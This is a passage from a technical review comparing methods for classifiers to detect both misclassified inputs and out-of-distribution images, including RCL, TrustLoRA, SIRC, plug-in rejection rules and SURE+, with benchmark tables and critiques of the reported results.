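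| Fine-tuning with LogitNorm | Errors: AUROC | Errors: AURC | OOD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CRL only) | 86.92 | 76.93 | 71.97 |
| No safeguards | 84.50 | 90.73 | 84.02 |
| Weight penalty only | 85.38 | 87.14 | 82.24 |
| Averaging only | 85.68 | 82.59 | 82.73 |
| Penalty and averaging (RCL) | 86.14 | 80.56 | 80.95 |
| Average of first and last networks only | 86.52 | 77.76 | 78.90 |

Unprotected fine-tuning does less damage to error detection than they describe. It wipes out everything CRL had gained, but AUROC only falls to about the level of normal training (84.80%), far above the 79.37% of a network trained with LogitNorm throughout. OOD detection is also better than with LogitNorm throughout, at 84.02% against 82.19%. Adding ten epochs of LogitNorm to a well-trained network therefore avoids most of the conflict, even without safeguards. Accuracy stays steady during this stage,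 so a user who monitored only accuracy would not notice error detection getting worse.

Averaging is the more useful safeguard, since it beats the weight penalty in all three columns. Adding the penalty to averaging gains 0.5 points on error detection but loses 1.8 on OOD detection, which is a trade-off rather than a clear improvement. When Zhu and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 100 to 100,000, joint AUROC stayed between 86.97% and 87.73%. The penalty can be useful for shifting the balance between the two tasks, but it has little effect on joint performance.

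Other ways of protecting the old weights do about as well. Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses, which estimate each weight's importance differently, reached joint AUROCs of 87.07% and 87.31%. Learning without Forgetting reached 87.41%. DER did best, at 89.71%. It adds parameters to the network instead of relying only on the old ones.

Zhu and colleagues got a joint AUROC of 87.73% when they taught misclassification detection first and OOD detection second, compared with 85.63% in the reverse order and 83.60% with normal training. They suspect that OOD training removes some of the model's ability to detect misclassifications, which the later stage then has to rebuild. Replacing LogitNorm with OE raised joint AUROC to 88.15%, but OE needs outlier images and LogitNorm does not.

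The second stage can use even fewer resources. Tuning only the last block of ResNet110 gave a joint AUROC of 87.24%, but accuracy dropped from 73.92% to 72.59%. Tuning only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the features, gave a joint AUROC of 84.90%. Zhu and colleagues also report good results with a tenth of the training images.

### ImageNet and pretrained transformers

The gains are smaller on larger images. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 normally on 200 ImageNet classes, then applied RCL without CRL or FMFP. AUROC for detecting errors stayed at about 90.4%, while AUROC for detecting OOD images rose from 86.29% to 87.88%. Training from scratch with LogitNorm reached 91.80% on OOD images but only 86.91% on errors.

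LogitNorm nevertheless had the better joint AUROC, 94.11% against 92.61% for RCL. Zhu and colleagues state that this test contained equal numbers of errors and OOD images, but that cannot be right. With equal numbers, LogitNorm's joint AUROC could not exceed 93.5%, the average of its 86.91% on errors and a maximum of 100% on OOD images. OOD images must have outnumbered errors, which favours LogitNorm. If there were six OOD images for every error, reweighting the same results to equal numbers would put RCL narrowly ahead, by 91.7% to 91.1%.

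LogitNorm did not improve OOD detection on CIFAR-100 for a vision transformer pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection. Zhu and colleagues switched to FMFP and OE for this network, and joint AUROC rose only from 92.68% to 93.08%. Sequential training seems to help most when the starting network is poor at recognising unknown classes, which is often not the case for large pretrained networks.

### TrustLoRA stores each ability separately

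RCL commits the user to one compromise, because fine-tuning overwrites the weights that made the network good at finding errors. Zhu and Zhang raised this objection in 2025 and proposed TrustLoRA as an alternative. It freezes the network and stores each new ability in a low-rank adapter, a small addition to a weight matrix $W$:

$$z = (W + BA)x$$

If $W$ is 512 × 512, it contains 262,144 numbers. A rank-4 adapter uses a 512 × 4 matrix $B$ and a 4 × 512 matrix $A$, with 2,048 numbers each. TrustLoRA fills $A$ with random values and trains only $B$. For ResNet-18, the adapters are about 2% of the network's size.

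One adapter handles covariate shift. It learns from AugMix, which trains the network to give similar probabilities for an image and two altered copies. The other learns to detect new classes through OE. Zhu and Zhang train the adapters separately and then add them:

$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{cov}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{sem}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the change an adapter makes, not a temperature, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The paper uses 0.5 and reports that values from 0.4 to 0.6 work well. The user can change $\alpha$ without retraining, or remove the adapters to restore the original network. Subtracting the OE adapter weakened OOD detection on CIFAR-100 but had little effect on error detection, so the two abilities are at least partly separable.

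They tested it on the same mixture of corrupted and OOD images they used to compare OE with OpenMix. The results below are for ResNet-18 at the mildest of three corruption levels.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Errors: AUROC | OOD: AUROC | Joint: AUROC | Joint: AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 87.86 | 88.61 | 86.24 | 89.49 | 56.04 |
| CIFAR-10, RCL | – | – | – | 89.53 | 58.01 |
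| CIFAR-10, OE adapter | 87.38 | 89.89 | 96.06 | 93.51 | 43.63 |
| CIFAR-10, TrustLoRA | 90.77 | 91.40 | 93.68 | 93.67 | 28.68 |
| CIFAR-100, normal | 66.08 | 84.74 | 69.44 | 82.95 | 163.66 |
| CIFAR-100, RCL | – | – | – | 84.29 | 155.85 |
| CIFAR-100, OE adapter | 63.96 | 83.69 | 82.41 | 87.21 | 147.40 |
| CIFAR-100, TrustLoRA | 70.25 | 83.95 | 83.51 | 87.29 | 129.64 |

On shifted CIFAR-10, RCL has the same AUROC as normal training and a worse AURC. The AURC gap is widest at the strongest of the three shift levels, where RCL gets 132.03 and normal training gets 122.75. On shifted CIFAR-100, RCL improves AUROC by 1.3 to 2.5 points across the three levels.

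The CIFAR-10 result conflicts with the RCL paper, where RCL raised AUROC for errors on mildly corrupted images from 85.41% to 89.32% with ResNet110. The training recipe may partly explain the conflict. Zhu and Zhang describe fine-tuning a standard pretrained network at a learning rate of 0.001, a tenth of RCL's starting rate. If they trained RCL the same way, it lacked its first stage and LogitNorm could do little to change the weights. In their CIFAR-10 test, a LogitNorm adapter also did no better than normal training, with an AUROC of 89.41%, although training with LogitNorm from scratch reached 91.92%. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that RCL is sensitive to its settings than that it fails under covariate shift.

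TrustLoRA has the best joint results in the table, but most of its advantage over the OE adapter alone is higher accuracy. Their joint AUROC differs by less than 0.2 points on both datasets. The large improvements in AURC come with accuracy gains from AugMix of 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 on CIFAR-100.

The case for keeping the abilities separate is also less decisive than Zhu and Zhang suggest. They compared TrustLoRA with fine-tuning a whole network on CIFAR-100 using AugMix and OE together. TrustLoRA did better at the mildest corruption level, with an AURC of 129.64 against 138.92. At the next level, joint training had the lower AURC, 142.66 against 149.14, although TrustLoRA still had the higher AUROC.

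On clean images, TrustLoRA preserves error detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly weakens it on CIFAR-100. Zhu and Zhang restored it to about its original level by adding a third adapter trained for flat minima.

### Alternatives with a single training run

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) changes how logit length is treated, not the order of training. LogitNorm gives every training image a logit vector of the same length, whereas this method gives atypical images longer vectors than typical ones. A longer vector can reach a low loss without pointing exactly towards the correct label, so training adjusts its direction less. The method then uses the direction to measure confidence. If this approach is right, LogitNorm's harm may come from treating typical and atypical images alike rather than from controlling logit length.

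Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, question whether CRL is worth including. They tested the parts of SURE, a recipe that combines CRL with flat-minima training and RegMixup, on mixtures of ID and OOD images. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and the MSP as the score, removing CRL improved AURC slightly when the unknown classes resembled the known ones (from 188.4 to 187.3) and more when they didn't (from 367.9 to 352.5). With a large pretrained transformer on ImageNet, removing it made AURC slightly worse in both cases. They judged the benefit too small to justify the complexity and left CRL out of their new recipe, SURE+.

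These mixed tests can't show whether CRL still helps with clean errors alone. But SURE+ keeps flat-minima training and weight averaging, and averaging was the more useful safeguard in RCL's ablation. Li, Sha and colleagues left RCL out of their main comparisons, so it is unclear whether a second stage would improve a network trained this way.

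## Does using two scores together avoid the conflict?

RCL and TrustLoRA change the network so that one score can serve both tasks. Pairing leaves the network unchanged and computes two scores, one for how certain the label is and one for how familiar the input looks. This avoids most of the conflict if the combining rule relies on the MSP for ordinary-looking images. The improvement over the MSP alone is usually modest, and the largest published gains depend on thresholds chosen on the test data or on having samples of the OOD images in advance.

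### Which confusions are costly

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) consider a classifier that meets both known and unknown classes and should accept only correct predictions. It should reject both OOD images and misclassified ones, so confusing the two does no harm. The harmful error is confusing correct predictions with wrong ones, yet this improves results on ordinary OOD tests.

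A score can therefore do better in an OOD test just by giving errors more confidence. Xia and Bouganis found this with the energy score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200, using nature photographs from iNaturalist as OOD data. Energy beat the MSP at separating ID images from OOD images. But it was no better at separating correct predictions from OOD images (94.13% AUROC, against 94.23% for the MSP), and it was worse at separating correct predictions from errors (82.05%, against 90.41%). Energy moved the errors closer to the correct predictions and hardly moved the OOD images.

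Combining several OOD scores doesn't address the conflict. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) combines scores by majority vote, among other rules, and reports better OOD detection. But if every score in the vote ranks errors on clean data badly, the vote probably will too.

### How SIRC combines two scores

Xia and Bouganis propose Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). Its first score, $S_1$, comes from the softmax and is either the MSP or the negative entropy. The second, $S_2$, comes from the features and should be lower for OOD images. They tried two versions of $S_2$, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute feature values) and the negated residual. The residual measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. On their own, both versions detect errors no better than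 chance, with AUROCs of about 48%.

The combined score is

$$C = -\,(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\,\big(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\big)$$

where $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest value that $S_1$ can take. For the MSP this is 1, so the first bracket is $1 - \text{MSP}$, the network's own estimate of its chance of error. The second bracket multiplies that estimate when the features look unusual.

Setting $a$ and $b$ requires only ID images. The user computes $S_2$ on the training set, finds its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and sets $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$. The multiplier then depends on how many standard deviations $S_2$ is from the ID mean:

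| Position of $S_2$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 above the mean | 1.02 |
| At the mean | 1.05 |
| 1 below | 1.14 |
| 3 below | 2.00 |
| 6 below | 21.1 |

The multiplier barely changes among ordinary images. Two images within one standard deviation of the mean can swap places only if their values of $1 - \text{MSP}$ differ by less than about 11%, so the softmax ranking mostly stays the same. But an image with an MSP of 0.98 and features six standard deviations below the mean gets a score of −0.42, the same as an image with average features and an MSP of 0.60.

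### Almost no cost for errors, uneven gains for OOD images

Xia and Bouganis trained the ResNet-50 five times and tested it on nine OOD datasets. The table gives FPR95 for each kind of failure, with correct predictions as the positives. ViM is an OOD score that adds energy and the residual.

| Score | Errors accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.13% | 43.25% |
| SIRC with MSP and residual | 52.10% | 34.98% |
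| Negative entropy | 54.05% | 38.24% |
| SIRC with entropy and residual | 54.01% | 30.05% |
| Energy | 69.79% | 35.32% |
| ViM | 78.13% | 38.14% |

SIRC with the MSP accepts about as few OOD images as the energy score does, without that score's losses in misclassification detection. Across three convolutional architectures, SIRC lowered AUROC for detecting misclassifications by less than 0.2 points.

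SIRC's average OOD gain comes mostly from images that look nothing like the training data. When it combines the MSP with the residual, two of the nine datasets, random noise and textures, account for 84% of the improvement. The share of images accepted fell from 56.83% to 10.97% on noise, but rose slightly, from 59.74% to 60.03%, on the ImageNet classes most similar to the training classes.

SIRC does only slightly worse than the MSP alone when its second score is poor. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 38.09%. SIRC with the residual accepted 27.31% of these frames, against 26.52% for the MSP. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 44.55%, against 14.19% for energy alone.

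The best score also depends on how much each type of failure contributes to the risk. Xia and Bouganis varied the share of OOD images and the relative penalty for accepting them. The MSP did best when ID errors made up most of the risk, and SIRC with entropy and the residual did best in most other cases.

### Adding the scores instead of multiplying them

SIRC multiplies two brackets, and the first is zero when the MSP is exactly 1, so such an image gets the highest possible score however strange its features are. With an MSP of 0.9999, the features must be about ten standard deviations below the mean before the image ranks as low as an ordinary one with an MSP of 0.9. SIRC can therefore easily accept an OOD image on which the network is extremely confident.

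The optimal rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derived adds a term for label uncertainty to a term for the density ratio. Their plug-in version replaces the unknown quantities with available scores. It rejects an input when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\, s_{\text{sc}}(x) - \frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{ood}}(x)} < 1 - 2c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$$

Here $s_{\text{sc}}$ is a confidence score such as the MSP, and $s_{\text{ood}}$ is an OOD score that is used in place of $p(x|\text{in})/p(x|\text{out})$. As before, $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for rejecting an ID input, and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an OOD input.

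In effect, this rule sets an MSP threshold that rises as the input looks less like ID data. With both penalties at 0.1, the rule accepts an input that is ten times as common among ID data as among OOD data only if its MSP is at least 0.89. If the input is only twice as common, the threshold is 0.94. If it is less common among ID data than among OOD data, the rule rejects it whatever its MSP.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach the same form from a slightly different goal, which requires the system to accept a minimum share of ID inputs. They prove that the best boundary between accepted and rejected inputs is a straight line when the axes are the expected loss from the label and the density ratio. SIRC's boundary is a curve, so it cannot be optimal in general.

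The proof assumes that both quantities are known. They also prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can learn a near-optimal rule for every OOD distribution from ID examples alone. A user therefore has to either guess what OOD inputs will look like or collect some.

### The second score matters more than the formula

Narasimhan and colleagues first tested the plug-in rule with the same two feature scores as SIRC and no OOD training data. Half of each test set was OOD, and the evaluation penalized accepting an OOD image three times as heavily as accepting a misclassified one. They report the area under the resulting risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 with house numbers as OOD data, the area was 0.318 for the MSP, 0.270 for SIRC with the residual and 0.204 for the plug-in rule with the residual. With textures as OOD data, the plug-in rule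 was the worst of the three, at 0.461 against 0.350 for the MSP.

Results on ImageNet were just as sensitive to the choice of score. The plug-in rule beat the MSP on five of eight OOD datasets when it used the residual, but lost on all eight when it used the L1 norm. Neither score is a density ratio, so the formula is not guaranteed to be optimal with either.

Franc and colleagues compared the formulas more directly, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their metric is a risk averaged over all levels of ID acceptance. This risk gives equal weight to the error rate among accepted ID images and the share of OOD images accepted. The table shows the metric in percent, and lower is better. The learned ratio comes from a small model trained to distinguish ID features from an unlabelled mixture that is half OOD.

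| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| SIRC with GradNorm | 16.99 | 12.96 | 7.70 | 10.24 | 9.80 |
| Sum of MSP and ReAct terms | 17.85 | 13.37 | 6.76 | 8.62 | 8.77 |
| SIRC with learned ratio | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Sum with learned ratio | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

With existing OOD scores such as GradNorm and ReAct, neither formula always performs best, though SIRC does better on the two datasets closest to ImageNet. With the learned ratio, addition performs much better, as the theorem suggests.

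But the learned ratio had a large advantage because Franc and colleagues trained it on up to half of the OOD samples and tested it on the rest, so it had already seen the kind of OOD image in the test. Narasimhan and colleagues also learned a ratio from mixed data. When the OOD images in that mixture came from a different source than the test images, their learned version often did worse than the versions that used only ID data. The large gains therefore apply to a user who can record inputs from the deployed system and expects future unknown inputs to resemble past ones.

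### Two thresholds instead of one

Li, Sha and colleagues avoid combining the scores into one number. Their system accepts an image only if its OOD score reaches one threshold and its MSP reaches another:

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

They introduce two metrics for this rule. One is DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring), which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly classified. Recall is the number of these images divided by the number of all ID images, so it can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a test set has 100 ID images and 50 OOD images, and the system accepts 10 OOD images and 70 ID images, 63 of which it classifies correctly. Precision is 63/80, recall is 63/100, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.70. DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs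 of thresholds.

DS-AURC extends the risk-coverage curve to two scores. Coverage is the share of ID images accepted, and risk is the share of accepted images that are either misclassified or OOD. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, for example a strict MSP threshold with a loose OOD threshold, or the reverse. DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage and averages these risks.

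Neither metric can be worse than its single-score version, because the search for the best pair of thresholds includes every single-score rule. If either the OOD threshold or the MSP threshold is so low that every image passes it, the rule is the same as using the other score alone.

This guarantee does not extend to deployment, because the search uses the test labels and DS-AURC may pick a different pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. Even pairing the MSP with itself lowers AURC (times 1,000) from 202.59 to 202.38, although the second threshold adds no information, so differences of a few tenths are not meaningful.

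### Results with thresholds chosen on the test set

Li, Sha and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with two groups of OOD images. The near group contains photographs of similar objects, from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. These are the AURCs (times 1,000) for each score alone, and the DS-AURCs when the MSP is the other score:

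| OOD score | Near: alone | Near: with MSP | Far: alone | Far: with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.59 | 202.38 | 368.07 | 367.56 |
| KNN | 220.78 | 197.30 | 347.05 | 334.68 |
| Energy | 205.79 | 197.99 | 345.83 | 342.04 |
| Mahalanobis | 339.54 | 201.78 | 464.67 | 355.07 |
| Gram | 536.12 | 201.14 | 548.61 | 313.08 |

KNN alone is worse than the MSP with near OOD images and better with far ones. Using the two together beats either score alone in both tests, and lowers AURC compared with the MSP by 2.6% for near images and 9.1% for far ones.

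The Gram score, which detects unusual correlations between features, is the worst score in the table when used alone, but combined with the MSP it gives the best result on far images. A score can rank images badly overall and still flag a group of OOD images on which the network is confident. A threshold on that score can pick out those images, and the MSP can rank the rest.

SIRC gets much of the same benefit on near images with one threshold. With entropy and the L1 norm, its AURC was 198.46, slightly above the 197.30 for KNN and the MSP, which had the advantage of the search. On far images, KNN and the MSP were clearly better, at 334.68 against 349.53 for SIRC. The plug-in rule with the L1 norm scored 202.61 on near images, almost the same as the MSP alone, probably because its OOD term was too small to change the ranking.

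On ImageNet, with the vision transformer DeiT-B, pairing KNN with the MSP lowered AURC from 241.44 to 229.33 for near images and from 98.15 to 79.05 for far ones. The Mahalanobis distance did better still, at 226.20 and 77.30. But the best F1 for KNN with the MSP was 70.55% on near images, the same as for the MSP alone, and 79.10% on far images, compared with 79.05% for the MSP alone. The pairing therefore helps users who accept fewer predictions and need those to be very reliable, but users who already operate at the threshold with the best F1 would gain practically nothing.

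By definition, an image has to pass both thresholds, so swapping the two scores shouldn't change the result. But Li, Sha and colleagues report a DS-F1 on near images of 67.46% with ViM as the OOD score and the MSP as the ID score, and 47.25% with the roles reversed. The second figure is also far below the 67.42% that the MSP reaches alone. Their threshold search probably treated the two roles differently. They conclude from these figures that ViM is a poor ID score, which may well be true but doesn't follow from this experiment.

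### Thresholds fixed in advance

It is fairer to choose the thresholds before using the test set. Li, Sha and colleagues did this once, with ReAct as the OOD score. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Rule | Validation set | Test set, thresholds from validation | Test set, best possible thresholds |
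|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still improves on the MSP by 1.6 points and on ReAct by 1.1. This is better evidence for pairing than any DS-AURC figure, although it comes from one pair of scores and one OOD test set, with no measure of variation between runs.

The choice of thresholds made a bigger difference than the second score. The pair needs two thresholds, and it loses 5.9 points when they are chosen on the validation set instead of being the best ones for the test set. The MSP threshold was 0.927 on the validation set, but the best value on the test set was 0.371. The validation set needs a strict MSP threshold because its CIFAR-10 pictures resemble the known classes. On the test set, ReAct can reject most digits on its own, so a strict MSP threshold mainly discards correct predictions.

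### SURE+ improves the network behind the scores

Li, Sha and colleagues also ask how to train a network for both tasks. They started from SURE, which targets misclassifications. With the MSP as the score, SURE lowered AURC for clean errors on CIFAR-100 from 61.64 to 44.59, but it lowered AUROC for far OOD images from 79.31% to 74.24%. Here a method for detecting errors harmed OOD detection, which is the reverse of the usual conflict.

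Besides the correctness ranking loss, SURE+ drops a special output layer, and it uses a newer method for finding flat minima. It also adds RegPixMix, which blends training images with textured pictures but keeps the original label. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, all with the MSP alone:

| Training | Accuracy | Clean errors: AURC | Near OOD: AUROC | Far OOD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
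| Normal | 77.32 | 61.64 | 80.82 | 79.31 |
| SURE | 80.55 | 44.59 | 79.23 | 74.24 |
| SURE+ without RegPixMix | 80.79 | 43.29 | 81.14 | 77.16 |
| SURE+ | 81.66 | 39.44 | 82.06 | 82.95 |

SURE+ improves every column, so even a single score can avoid the conflict. Part of the AURC gain comes from the 4.3-point rise in accuracy. RegPixMix provides the whole improvement on far OOD images, since without it the network does worse on them than a normally trained one.

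The clean results also support dropping the ranking loss. Removing it changed AURC for clean errors from 44.66 to 43.68 on CIFAR-100, which is within the variation between runs, and from 24.41 to 24.51 on ImageNet.

The gains from better training and from pairing scores add up for far OOD images. On mixed tests with far images, adding KNN as the OOD score lowered the DS-AURC of SURE+ from 314.04 with the MSP alone to 252.85. With near images, it was 173.45 with or without KNN. This was well below the 197.30 for KNN and the MSP together on a normally trained network, so training helped more than pairing on near images.

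On ImageNet, SURE+ raised the accuracy of a large pretrained transformer from 86.89% to 88.49% and lowered AURC for clean errors from 28.28 to 22.54. It also had the lowest DS-AURC with far OOD images, 31.56 when paired with ReAct. With near OOD images, its best result was 144.71, while a network trained with ordinary PixMix and paired with the Mahalanobis distance reached 139.82. Li, Sha and colleagues nevertheless describe SURE+'s joint results as consistently the best. They did not test outlier exposure or OpenMix with two scores, and list this as future work.

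### Pairing on clean data

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) shows that the optimal rule reduces to Chow's rule when a test set contains no OOD images. A search on the test set can imitate this by setting the OOD threshold so low that every image passes, but a deployed system can't. If its OOD threshold lets 95% of ID images through, it rejects about 500 of every 10,000 clean images as unfamiliar, however certain their labels are. On CIFAR-100, where KNN ranks errors less well than the MSP, rejecting 500 images by MSP instead would probably have caught more errors.

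SIRC has no separate OOD threshold, and Xia and Bouganis found almost no cost on clean data. But they tested only convolutional networks. Heng and Soh included SIRC in their tests of clean errors, along with sums of the logit margin and their redesigned distances. These are the AURCs, times 1,000:

| Model and data | MSP | SIRC | Logit margin | Margin + Δ-KNN | Margin + Δ-MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
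| CLIP, ImageNet | 90.8 | 163 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| EVA, ImageNet | 33.2 | 36.8 | 23.3 | 23.1 | 22.6 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 122 | 123 | 124 | 120 | 122 |

SIRC does slightly worse than the MSP on the reviews, 11% worse with EVA, and much worse with CLIP. Its normalised AURC with CLIP is 1.04, about what a random ranking would get.

A possible reason is that CLIP's softmax seems to have been nearly flat. With 1,000 classes, the top probability might then vary only between 0.0011 and 0.0013, so the first bracket of the SIRC formula, $1 - \text{MSP}$, would be almost the same for every image. Even the small changes in the multiplier among ordinary images would then decide the ranking. SIRC preserves the softmax ranking only if the softmax scores are well spread out.

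Adding a distance to the margin improves on the margin alone in all three rows, by 18% with CLIP and by about 3% with EVA and on the reviews. Heng and Soh weight the second score to give the two similar magnitudes. Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS carry information about errors that a plain familiarity score lacks. Combining scores is not enough by itself, since AURC only fell from 48.3 to 48.2 when Heng and Soh added the MSP to the margin with CLIP.
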